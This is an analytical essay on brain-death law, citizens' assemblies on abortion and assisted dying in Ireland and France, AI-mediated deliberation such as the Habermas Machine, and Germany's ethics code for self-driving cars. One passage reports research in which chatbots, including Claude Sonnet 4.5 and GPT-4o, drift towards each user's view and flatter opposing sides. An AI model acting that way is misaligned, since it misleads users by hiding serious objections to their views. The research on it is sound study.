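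The law soon became confused. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage, without his family's consent. The surgeons won the family's lawsuit in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated. Kansas had meanwhile passed the first law to recognise brain death, at the request of a transplant programme. Critics disliked its references to transplants, which suggested that organ donors might be declared dead by a different standard from everyone else. By 1980 the states were using three model laws and many variations of their own, so a patient could in principle be legally dead in one state but not in another.

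People also disagreed about how much of the brain had to fail. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought a person was dead once consciousness had gone for good, even if the body still breathed on its own. The neonatologist Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued that doctors could be certain of death only if the whole brain had been physically destroyed, because a function that had stopped might return. Others took a middle position, requiring the loss of all brain function but not the destruction of the tissue.

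The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, which the President's Commission defended in *Defining Death* the following year, took this middle position. Under the Act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must determine death by "accepted medical standards".

The drafters used an idea that Alexander Capron, later the commission's executive director, had worked out with Leon Kass in 1972. Capron and Kass distinguished four levels: the concept of death, the general bodily standards for it, the criteria doctors apply, and the particular tests. A legislature could fix the standards, leave the criteria and tests to doctors, and say nothing about the concept. This was a conceptual resolution, because it replaced the question of what death is with the question of when the law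 should treat someone as dead. The commission openly said it feared that going further would lead down "arcane philosophical paths" and cost the Act support.

People with very different views could accept the Act. Someone who thought death was the end of heartbeat and breathing could keep using that standard for nearly every patient. Someone who thought death was the end of the brain could treat a stopped heart as a sign that the brain had died. Veatch's supporters wanted to count more patients as dead, but they agreed that everyone the Act counted as dead was dead. People who feared for patients in a vegetative state could see that the Act still counted those patients as alive. The Act mainly went against those who believed that a person with a beating heart is alive.

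The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected at once that the Act gave two standards without explaining how they were related. They thought all death was brain death, and that a stopped heart was only a way of detecting it. In 1981 the Law Reform Commission of Canada proposed a law based on this view. It was tidier than the American Act, but Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, notes the irony that only Manitoba adopted it, while most American states passed the Uniform Act with little or no change. This is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in other ways, but it suggests the American drafters were right about what legislators would accept.

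### Where the wording gave way

Some bodies keep working long after a diagnosis of brain death. Advisory Board (2022) mentions that such patients can go through puberty or carry a pregnancy. Defenders of brain death reply that machines can keep parts of a body alive after the organism as a whole has died. Many opponents agree that death is the end of the organism as a whole, but they deny that these patients have reached it, and a patient going through puberty is a good example for their view.

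The phrase "all functions" caused a more awkward problem, because the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, can survive swelling that destroys the rest of the brain. It survives because much of its blood comes from vessels outside the skull. The hypothalamus helps to make a hormone that stops the kidneys from losing too much water. Bernat writes that up to half of the patients who meet every standard criterion for brain death still produce enough of this hormone to prevent the water loss. According to Scientific American, no country requires doctors to check for it.

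The President's Commission had tried to prevent such difficulties by distinguishing brain functions, which a doctor can observe in an examination, from the activity of isolated cells. But keeping the body's water in balance seems to be a function, and Bernat, who defends brain death, concedes that patients who retain it do not meet the Act's requirement. The American Academy of Neurology considers the remaining function inconsequential. That may be medically sound, but a judge still has to interpret the Act's requirement that "all" brain functions have ceased.

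"Irreversible" was ambiguous too. Suppose a dying patient has asked doctors not to resuscitate her, and her heart stops. They might be able to restart it, but they won't, so they declare her dead. Her circulation has stopped permanently, meaning that nobody will restore it, but perhaps not irreversibly, meaning that nobody could. The difference matters mainly if she is an organ donor, because surgeons may start operating about five minutes after her circulation stops, and if the law requires irreversible loss, she may still be alive. Capron told Bernat that the commission had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent".

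### The attempt to rewrite the Act

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, the body of state-appointed lawyers that had issued the original Act, set up a drafting committee to revise it. More than 100 observers took part, including neurologists, philosophers, transplant organisations and advocacy groups. The committee refused early on to drop brain death from the law. It also accepted that when a statute conflicts with the best medical practice, the statute should normally change. This was a reasonable principle for lawyers, but it favoured the neurologists from the start.

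In June 2023 the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft for discussion only, set two definitions side by side.

| | Keep the old standard | Change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart and lungs | Irreversible loss of circulation and breathing | Permanent loss of circulation and breathing |
| Brain | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain | Permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes |

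The new brain standard would have closed the gap between law and practice, because it listed what doctors test for. The American Catholic bishops objected that the law would then declare people dead while part of their brain still worked. In a joint submission with a Catholic bioethics centre, the bishops' conference called this a standard of "partial brain death" and asked the commission to keep the old wording (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). Changing medical practice instead could also have closed the gap, by requiring a scan to prove that no blood was reaching the brain. Bernat expected neurologists to resist this because they regard brain death as a bedside diagnosis, and transplant organisations to resist it because it would mean fewer donors.

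Participants also argued about whether doctors need the family's consent to test for brain death. In the apnoea test, doctors stop the ventilator's breaths to see whether the patient starts breathing unaided. Some doctors think the family should have to agree, because the test carries risks. Others think that determining whether someone is dead is not a treatment that a family can decline. The argument is only partly about safety, because a family that can refuse the test can prevent a declaration of brain death.

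The draft included an optional section that would have made this power explicit. A patient, relative or other surrogate could object to a declaration of brain death before testing began, and the hospital would have to comply. According to *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* (Ludka, Hurse and Brummett, 2025), the Catholic Medical Association supported such a clause on grounds of religious freedom, while other supporters cited the danger of mistaken diagnosis or the legal rights of families. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons and several state hospital associations opposed it.

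That autumn the committee's leaders paused the work. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, they wrote that they would "continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent" but would schedule no more meetings. Most participants had wanted some revision. A survey of organisations, reported by Medical Xpress (2023), found support for changing the Act but deep division between medical and advocacy groups over how to change it. Even if the commission had approved a draft, it would have had to pass fifty legislatures, and state politics was much more polarised than in 1980. OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) quotes Peter Langrock, a Vermont lawyer on the committee, as saying "If it's not broke, don't fix it." He feared that revision would only make state laws diverge.

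Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who had led the committee, observe in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024) that revising a statute is a different task from writing one where none exists. This difference probably explains the stall better than any of the disputed phrases. In 1980, failure to agree would have left a patchwork of laws that almost nobody wanted, whereas in 2023 it left the existing Act, which each group could read in its own way. The bishops took "all functions" literally and the neurologists took it loosely, so both preferred the old words to a new text that would have ruled out one of their readings.

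The Act was therefore a real resolution for most patients, by the test for verbal agreements. A bishop and a neurologist should both call a patient dead if the entire brain, including the hypothalamus, has stopped working, but they may well disagree if the hypothalamus still works.

### What has happened since

Clinton still described the pause as indefinite in December 2025. Meanwhile, families and transplant surgeons have faced the questions the committee could not settle.

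On Memorial Day 2026, two-year-old Annelise Camp nearly drowned in a hotel pool. Her doctors in Houston said they had run out of treatments and advised testing her for brain death. Her parents sued to prevent the test, which Ma (2026), in *Texas family fights for the right to deny brain death testing*, describes as a new strategy, since most such fights begin after the diagnosis. Suing early makes sense because Texas law lets a hospital withdraw support once a patient is declared brain-dead. John Seago, the president of Texas Right to Life, which backed the family, explained that "a dead person has no rights" (KTBB, *Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny brain*, 2026).

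A judge temporarily barred the test. The hospital asked 36 other hospitals to take her. Thirty-five declined, and the last wanted her tested first. According to ABC News' *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026), her parents eventually moved her to a hospital in Louisiana. Her breathing tubes were removed in August, and she died quickly. The family did not say why they had ended life support. The case left the law unchanged because this judge's order does not bind other courts, and no Texas court appears to have decided whether families may refuse the test.

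Transplant surgeons have reopened Bernat's 1981 question of how the two standards of death fit together. In normothermic regional perfusion, doctors wait until a donor's heart has stopped, declare death, and minutes later use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs. They clamp the vessels to the head so that no blood reaches the brain. If all death is brain death, the pump does not bring the donor back to life. But if the donor is dead because circulation stopped, the doctors have just reversed that. Changing "irreversible" to "permanent" would not help, because a loss of circulation is permanent only if nobody restores it.

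The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross says that surgeons who do this are "taking organs from people who are no longer dead". NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that the American transplant network approved its first national rules for the procedure on 6 November 2026, after signs that blood had reached some donors' brains. The rules, set to take effect a month later, require surgeons to cut the vessels as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains away. Raymond Lynch, the federal official in charge of transplant policy, considers the procedure safe and ethical if surgeons do it properly. The rules make a donor's brain less likely to revive, but they do not settle whether the donor was dead in the first place.

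### Did the first settlement fail?

Clinton thinks the original drafters only postponed the problem, and that a lasting revision will need firmer philosophical commitments. Shared reasons would have helped with the new transplant procedure. Robert Cooke similarly wanted more guidance for the boards that had to apply the National Commission's rules on children. But the participants in 2023 were divided over those same commitments, so putting them into the statute would probably not have won more votes. Canada's experience also counts against Clinton's proposal.

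The Act achieved its purpose of giving the states a common rule, and thirty-seven states now have the Act itself as their law. For four decades, doctors could declare patients dead and surgeons could transplant their organs without first settling the nature of death. The rule proved inadequate for machines that hardly anyone had imagined, but that seems a poor reason to call it a failure. New techniques put pressure on the fourteen-day limit on embryo research in much the same way.

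The Act's long life is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Until about 2020 it lasted mainly because most people who used it were content with it. Since 2023 it has lasted partly because nobody can gather enough support for a replacement. Rawls's test was whether groups would keep an arrangement even if they had the power to change it, and some groups would not keep the Act. Texas Right to Life would end the legal recognition of brain death, and many neurologists would remove the phrase "all functions". Deadlock can keep a rule in place for a long time, but judges and hospital lawyers have to deal with its gaps case by case.

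### Letting people opt out

New Jersey found another way to deal with part of the disagreement. Many Orthodox Jews, and some Muslims, believe that a person whose heart is beating is alive. In 1991, largely in response to lobbying by the Orthodox community, the state exempted patients whose religion rejects brain death, so doctors may declare them dead only when their circulation and breathing have stopped. Other states offer less. Hospitals in New York and California must make a "reasonable accommodation", which gives the family some time before support ends.

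A religious exemption like New Jersey's comes closer to acceptance without defeat than anything else in this history. An Orthodox Jewish family there can support the law for its own reasons, because the law doesn't impose on the family a definition of death it believes is false, and the ordinary rule still applies to everyone else. Veatch and Ross would go further and let people choose among definitions of death for any reason. There is a good argument for at least dropping the religious condition, since a person can reject brain death just as seriously on philosophical grounds.

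The public is divided over whether hospitals should have to continue treatment when a family rejects a diagnosis of brain death. Ludka and colleagues showed 1,386 Americans a short film explaining brain death and then described such a case. About 42 per cent thought the hospital should have to continue treatment, and 24 per cent would want continued treatment for themselves. Brain-based declarations account for less than half of one per cent of American deaths, according to Thumma and colleagues. If a quarter of those patients opted out of being declared dead on that basis, the exemption would affect at most about one death in 800.

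Exempting people from the brain-death standard could strain intensive care, because a heart can keep beating for months after brain death and each such patient needs a bed there. The Stanford bioethicist David Magnus warns that without a clear line between life and death, these units would lose room for patients who could recover. Bernat fears chaos if everyone may choose their own definition. New Jersey's experience suggests that a narrow exemption is workable, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a quarter of patients used one. A legislature could limit the demand for beds by setting a maximum period for continued support, as New York and California in effect do. That might be enough for families who need time to accept a death, but it would not satisfy anyone who believes that switching off the ventilator kills the patient.

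Opt-outs also help only people who want to be left out of a practice. Someone who thinks surgeons kill brain-dead donors wants the surgeons to stop, and exempting her own family doesn't protect other donors. Opt-outs fail for embryo research for the same reason. A couple can refuse to donate their embryos, but John Marshall objected to what scientists did to everyone else's.

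## Do ordinary citizens reach better settlements than appointed members?

Officials appointed most of the people who wrote the rules on embryos and death, and H. Tristram Engelhardt suspected that officials tend to choose members who will agree. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want to select members largely at random. They also hope that people with no profession or cause to defend will find it easier to listen to one another.

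### How an assembly works

Organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population, and most people decline or never reply. The organisers then draw members by lot from those who accept, using quotas to make the group resemble the country. The French convention on the end of life set quotas for gender, age, region, education, occupation and urban or rural residence, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Citizens’ Convention in France 2022–2023*. Its members received a stipend, and the organisers paid for their travel, accommodation, food and childcare.

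The members then hear experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups, and vote on recommendations. The French convention divided its nine weekends equally between learning, deliberation and what it called harmonisation (newDemocracy Foundation, 2023).

A lottery prevents a minister from picking members for their opinions. But none of the French quotas concerned religion or views on euthanasia, and people willing to give up nine weekends may differ from those who are not. Chance adds some error too. If three-quarters of a country supports a proposal, a perfectly random group of 184 people will usually contain between 69 and 81 per cent who support it. The organisers also write the programme and choose the experts, so Engelhardt could have made the same complaint about the speakers that he made about the members.

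### Ireland and the Eighth Amendment

In 1983 Irish voters added an Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. It prevented parliament from legalising most abortions, and thousands of women a year travelled to England to have an abortion. In 2016 the government, whose members disagreed about the amendment, referred it to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people, chaired by Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge.

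The members spent five weekends on the subject. They heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision, and the public sent more than 12,000 submissions. In April 2017 the members voted in stages, starting with the constitution and ending with the details of a law.

| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the amendment in full? | 87% no |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it? | 56% replace or amend |
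| What should the new text do? | 57% leave abortion to parliament |
| Allow abortion without a stated reason? | 64% yes, nearly all with a time limit |

Voting in stages showed how much people agreed at each point. Someone who wanted abortion allowed only after rape and someone who wanted it allowed on request could both vote against keeping the amendment in full, then vote differently in later stages.

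A committee of 21 members of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, reviewed the recommendations, and the same thing happened there. In October 2017 it voted 15 to 3 against keeping the amendment in full, which left six options open. In December it voted 14 to 6 to delete the amendment without replacing it. The Oireachtas's *Joint Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution debate* (2017) shows that three of the six who voted no wanted a different kind of change. Hildegarde Naughton, for example, had voted with the majority in October but wanted voters to see the new law before they decided.

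The politicians therefore departed from the citizens' wording. Jan O'Sullivan, who proposed simply deleting the amendment, argued that parliament already had the power to legislate, so a new clause giving it that power would only cause confusion. The committee also dropped some of the assembly's wider grounds for abortion, and recommended allowing it without a stated reason up to twelve weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters voted to remove the amendment. That December, parliament passed a law with the twelve-week limit.

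Opponents did not think they had a fair hearing in parliament. In the October session, printed in Oireachtas' *Options for Constitutional Change*, Senator Rónán Mullen called the committee's work a "farcical and cynical process". He complained that most of its witnesses favoured abortion, that members had too little time to question them, and that the committee was voting before it had heard them all. Other members replied that he had stayed out of an hour-long private discussion of how to proceed. That rebuke may be fair, but it does not answer his objection to the early vote.

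In December another opponent defended the amendment because it had kept a question of life and death away from "political and judicial elites", and argued that without it voters would have to trust politicians not to keep liberalising the law. After the referendum Save the 8th, one of the main campaigns against repeal, called the result a tragedy and said majority support could not make a wrong right.

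It is unclear whether the assembly brought this about, because Irish opinion was moving long before it met. In 1992 voters protected the right to travel abroad for an abortion and the right to information about it. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar died in a Galway hospital that had refused her an abortion during a miscarriage, and large protests followed. Polls already showed large majorities for allowing abortion after rape or when the fetus could not survive.

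The polls showed much less support for abortion on request, though, and the assembly probably did make a difference on this question. The 64 per cent vote for it in the assembly surprised many politicians, who had expected something more cautious. After the committee adopted a twelve-week version, some of them came to support it, including Micheál Martin, the leader of the largest opposition party. The amendment would probably have been repealed sooner or later without an assembly, but the law that replaced it might well have been more restrictive.

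### France and the end of life

Under France's 2016 Claeys-Leonetti law, doctors may keep a patient deeply sedated until death if the patient will die soon and has suffering that treatment cannot relieve. They may not end a life on request. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2022 to reopen the question, and his prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, asked a citizens' convention whether the rules suited the situations people faced or needed to change.

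The convention's 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023, hosted by the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a state advisory body. CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) reports that 75.6 per cent of those voting wanted the law to allow active help to die, and 23.2 per cent did not. Active help covers assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it to them.

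The members agreed much more about care. According to CESE's final report, 97 per cent thought support for dying people had to improve. The members adopted 65 proposals, such as making palliative care available in every hospital and requiring nursing homes to have staff trained in it.

They agreed less about what form the help should take. About 40 per cent wanted to let patients choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia. Another 28 per cent wanted assisted suicide, with euthanasia only as an exception, partly to limit what carers would have to do. Ten per cent voted for assisted suicide alone and 3 per cent for euthanasia alone. They reached no conclusion on whether minors should qualify.

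The opponents' case was mostly practical. They said few people knew about the 2016 law and doctors seldom applied it, so France should try it properly first. They feared for people who were disabled, dependent or unable to judge clearly, and warned that many health workers did not want to take part. Outside the convention, opponents often objected on principle. Alliance Vita, a group that campaigns against euthanasia, wrote to Macron that presenting death as a solution to suffering was "contrary to human dignity".

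The convention seems to have treated its minority well. Halfway through, members formed groups according to their opinions. At one end were people who wanted only to apply the existing law, and at the other were people who would help anyone of sound judgment to die if they asked, whatever their health. Each group wrote its own case, and the final report includes them all. Ninety-two per cent of members approved the report, while 23 per cent opposed active help to die. If the same people voted both times, at least about two-thirds of those opponents approved the report. They were accepting it as a fair account of the convention, not endorsing its main recommendation.

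There is little sign that the majority pressured the minority into changing sides. At an earlier vote in February, 75 per cent voted yes and 19 per cent no, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. By April the yes vote had barely moved and the no vote had risen to 23 per cent, whereas groupthink would normally have lowered it. Only 167 of the 184 members were present in February, according to CESE, so the rise could have come from absent members and people who had not yet taken a side.

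Critics thought the outcome was fixed beforehand. An opinion article in The European Conservative called the convention an "arbitrary Areopagus", after the council of ancient Athens, and said that the organisers had steered its debates towards what Macron already wanted. In *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens’ Convention*, the official guarantors, whose job was to watch over the quality of the discussion, praise the overwhelming majority of members but say that a small minority were not committed to deliberation. Their account is reassuring about the members' behaviour, but the critics were mainly worried about the organisers.

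### From the convention to the law

Macron's first bill lapsed when he dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024. Parliament then split the subject into two bills, one on palliative care and one on assisted dying. At first reading in May 2025, the Assembly approved the palliative care bill by 560 votes to none and the assisted dying bill by 305 to 199. A single bill would have forced opponents of assisted dying to vote against better palliative care.

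The Senate, which has a conservative majority, rejected assisted dying. The Assembly, which has the last word, passed the bill on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241 (Corbet and Petrequin, 2026, *France’s National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*). The law appeared in the official journal on 19 August (RTL, 2026, *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français*). Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, expected both laws to need much preparation before they could take effect in 2027.

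To qualify, patients must be adults with a serious and incurable illness in an advanced or terminal phase. They must be suffering unbearably and remain able to make an informed choice until the last moment. Patients take the drug themselves unless they physically cannot, in which case a doctor or nurse may give it. Parliament chose this form, which 28 per cent of the convention had wanted, over the open choice that 40 per cent had wanted. The outcome resembles that of the cloning moratorium in President Bush's bioethics council. Members who wanted no change, or assisted suicide alone, would mostly have preferred the narrower form to an open choice, and together with the 28 per cent they outnumbered the 40 per cent.

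Opponents gained a little more after the vote. The convention had voted by 78 per cent for a right for individual health workers to refuse to take part. On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld the law but extended this right to pharmacists who do not want to prepare the drug, and to whole institutions if patients have an alternative nearby (LCP, *Fin de vie, loi agricole, réseaux sociaux…*). Catholic hospitals and care homes had asked for the institutional right. A draft decree of December 2026 addresses another of the minority's concerns. If a patient wants palliative care, the doctor must contact a specialist team, and the assisted-dying procedure ends if the patient cannot get that care (Robillard (2026), in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*).

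None of this has won over those who object on principle. The French Church calls the law a grave break with its understanding of humanity, and Pope Leo XIV repeatedly attacked assisted dying during a visit in September. Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur en janvier* (2026) reports that the president of the Jérôme Lejeune Foundation has promised to challenge the decrees in court. The health minister still expects the law to apply from January 2027. France elects a new president a few months later, so Rawls's test may come early if opponents win power and have to decide whether to keep a law they voted against.

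French public opinion, like Irish opinion, had already shifted. Corbet and Petrequin note that polls show support rising for two decades. France's national ethics committee had also published an opinion in September 2022, before the convention met. Most of its members saw an ethical way to allow help to die under strict conditions, and eight recorded reservations. The appointed committee and the convention came to much the same conclusion, each with a dissenting minority. But the convention made that conclusion harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few professors, and it gave legislators a detailed record of where ordinary people disagreed.

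### What happens when like-minded people talk

Discussion does not always make people more moderate. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about sixty people in Colorado into ten small groups. Half the groups came from Boulder, a liberal city, and half from Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and the researchers screened people to make sure they fitted their city's reputation. The groups discussed whether the United States should sign a climate treaty, whether to allow affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to form civil unions. Everyone recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

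The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions, and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Members of each group ended up closer to one another, while the two cities moved further apart. Psychologists call this group polarisation. A person who favours a treaty for two reasons hears several more from people on the same side and few against. That person also becomes more confident on finding that everyone else agrees. Some people also shift their views to keep up with the group.

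In James Fishkin's deliberative polls, organisers recruit a random sample, give everyone balanced briefing papers, mix people of different views in small groups with trained moderators, and let the groups question experts from competing sides. Participants do not have to agree, and they fill in a private questionnaire at the start and another at the end. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters to discuss five divisive issues over a long weekend. They found that Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together than those in a control group who stayed at home.

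One weekend might be a lucky case, but Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn later examined 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme or for privileged members to get their way. If anything, views moderated slightly. Fishkin invented the method, so he has an interest in the result, but the body of evidence is large. It also fits the Colorado study well, since the Colorado groups lacked the opponents, moderators and briefing papers that deliberative polls provide.

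The mix of people at each table therefore matters as much as the mix in the whole assembly. If 23 per cent of an assembly opposes a proposal and the organisers seat people at random, eight to a table, about one table in eight will have no opponent. Reseating people often is an easy remedy. The French opinion groups ran the opposite risk, because they put like-minded people together on purpose. But the vote held steady between February and April, which suggests the groups did little harm. They may even have helped the minority, who could work out their best arguments without having to defend every sentence.

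The philosopher Bernard Reber thinks Fishkin's method avoids the difficult work of writing proposals together. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025), he describes deliberative polls as interactive surveys that give people no chance to do this. He is right that answering a questionnaire is easier than drafting a law on assisted dying. But drafting together also puts people under pressure to agree, which they don't face when they answer a questionnaire privately.

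### The Habermas Machine

Writing a text that a whole group can accept takes time and a skilled chair. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of an AI system that does the drafting. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people in a fair discussion should yield only to the better argument. It works as follows:

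1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The participants read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
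6. The system drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms, ranks them in the same way, and returns the best one to the group.

The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Their own opinions also moved closer together. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, roughly as if four people in an evenly divided group of 100 had changed sides. The revised statements gave considerable space to dissenters' criticisms. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

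The system uses both routes to agreement. Steps 3 and 4 are numerical because they search for the text that wins a predicted vote. But the language model can also reword the issue in step 2, and a good rewording may show people that they disagree less than they thought. The ranking does not distinguish a real solution from a vague but agreeable statement, since either may score well with everyone.

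Flechtner (2026) presses this point in *The Deliberative Deficit*. A high ranking shows that people like a statement, but they might like it because they reasoned their way to common ground or because the machine produced wording that offended nobody. Flechtner argues that the rankings don't show which explanation is right, but does not call the result wrong. The criticism is a little too harsh in one respect, because Tessler and colleagues also measured people's own positions on the questions, and those converged. But the participants never talked to one another directly, and nobody tested whether they came to understand why the others disagreed.

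### Can language models deliberate?

Some researchers want to go further and let language models join discussions, for instance to speak for people who are absent. Flechtner tested how well groups of models deliberate on questions that real citizens' assemblies had considered. Each group of five agents answered a survey, discussed the topic for two rounds, and answered the survey again. The study used eleven set-ups of leading models from late 2025, twelve topics and three sets of instructions, and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. A third of the runs skipped the discussion to provide a baseline.

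The main measure was the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists built to detect meta-consensus. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings match and how closely their rankings match, each on a scale from −1 to 1. They then take the average gap between the two numbers, double it, and subtract the result from 1:

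DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between agreement on considerations and agreement on policies)

Suppose two people match at 0.8 on considerations but 0.3 on policies. The gap is 0.5, so their score is 0. If they disagree equally about both, at −0.5 each, the gap is 0 and they score a perfect 1. Two people can therefore score highly on the index without agreeing, as long as their differences over policy follow from their differences over reasons.

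The models scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, nearly matching the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. They improved much less than people did on the index. Human assemblies gained about 0.10, models with detailed instructions about good deliberation gained about 0.03, and models only asked to deliberate showed no reliable gain. The models did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Discussion lowered their scores on more contested questions, including Swiss health reform and begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

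The models also started with too little disagreement. Flechtner measured the distance between participants' survey answers and found that the models started about a third as far apart as people did. Discussion brought people closer together, while the models moved slightly apart. In the transcripts, the models praised one another's points and built elaborate policies together, but rarely defended incompatible positions.

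Flechtner then gave the agents personas based on the views of real assembly members. With these personas, the agents started further apart than people did, but their scores still did not improve. Human members had mostly moved closer on policy choices. The models moved closer on the considerations, but their policy choices did not change, as if the reasons were being fitted to a conclusion. The study was a small pilot of 60 discussions on three topics.

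The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because members of a citizens' assembly may have days of evidence and conversation, while the agents had two rounds of text. Newer models may also do better. But the lack of variety will be hard to fix with more intelligence alone, because models learn from much the same writing and companies train them in similar ways. A committee of five copies of one model has even less variety than the hand-picked commissions Engelhardt criticized.

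A single model can hide disagreement too. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that chatbots learn to agree with users because people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. If a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying each ask the same chatbot about the French law, it may tell the supporter that the law respects freedom and the opponent that it endangers vulnerable people. The two answers look balanced together, but neither person has heard a serious objection to their own view.

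Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to flag contested questions, point out the conflict, and change position only for a reason. In their small tests on contested questions, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom gave a good reason. Each conversation involved only one user, so the tests do not show how a model would mediate between five people. Having to satisfy several people at once may make a mediator less likely to flatter any one of them, but it could still learn to flatter the group by leaving out their disagreements.

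### Agreement when nothing depends on it

The volunteers in Tessler's study endorsed statements that no government had promised to follow. If they discussed whether to lower the voting age, nobody gained or lost the right to vote as a result. The lack of consequences makes it easier to be generous and removes most of people's reasons for refusing to compromise. John Marshall might have accepted a well-phrased paragraph on respect for the embryo, but he would not sign a recommendation that let scientists destroy embryos.

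A statement that most people endorse may still show a committee that two sides share more than they believed, or supply wording that neither finds insulting, which Bush's council needed before it could discuss cloning. But it is weak evidence that the sides would accept the same law. In the French convention, 97 per cent agreed that care for the dying had to improve. That agreement held in parliament, which could spend money on care, and nobody voted against the care bill. Allowing help to die had 76 per cent support in the convention, but only 55 per cent of the deputies' votes by the end. Deputies are not a random sample, so the difference does not show that citizens would have changed their minds. But the deputies had to agree on who would qualify, who would give the drug and which hospitals could refuse.

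Anyone using such a machine to prepare a real decision could apply the test for verbal agreements before announcing that the group agrees. Suppose five people all rank first the sentence "The law should respect a dying person's wishes while protecting the vulnerable." They could easily give different answers if a mediator asked each of them separately about a man with six months to live whose pain doctors can control, a woman with early dementia, and a patient whose nearest palliative-care team has no room.

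## What happens when mixed bodies write rules for AI behaviour?

In July 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed a committee to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its hardest task was to say what a car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. A programmer has to decide this in advance for every car that runs the same software, whereas a human driver reacts in a fraction of a second and a court judges the reaction afterwards. Luetge, who sat on the committee, notes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that hardly any country had asked a broad group of independent experts for an ethics code before regulating such cars.

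The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had fourteen members. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of Germany's constitutional court. The others included philosophers, engineers, a criminal lawyer, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and the heads of the national consumer federation and the main motoring club. Daimler and Volkswagen each had an executive on the commission, but no cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation had a seat. The members held five full meetings, questioned outside experts and rode in test cars. They published twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (June 2017), nine months after they first met.

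### Whom may a car hit?

One rule requires cars to damage property or injure animals if this will prevent injury to people. The members knew the rule had exceptions, since a car that hits a road tanker could cause an oil spill. They adopted it anyway, because engineers could program it and it would give the right result in most accidents.

Another rule forbids cars to choose between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. For example, a car may not spare a child over a pensioner on the grounds that the child has longer to live. People can support this rule for different reasons. A bishop may believe that every human life is sacred, while a carmaker may not want to defend a ranking of victims in court.

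The members had much more trouble deciding how numbers should count, such as when a car can hit either one person or three. Under their rule, nobody may "offset victims against one another", but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These two statements come from different lines of thought.

The first comes from a 2006 constitutional court ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission likewise refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several.

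The second argument starts from the fact that a programmer does not know who the victims will be. If four people are equally likely to be the one standing alone, a car that hits the lone person gives each of them a one in four chance of being hit, while a car that hits the other three gives each a three in four chance. All four would choose the first car beforehand. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers the risk for everyone.

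The commission thought this argument could work only if the programming reduced the risk to every road user equally. That condition is hard to meet, because someone who usually cycles alone will be in the smaller group more often than a family travelling together. A rule that protects larger groups therefore reduces her risk less and may even increase it.

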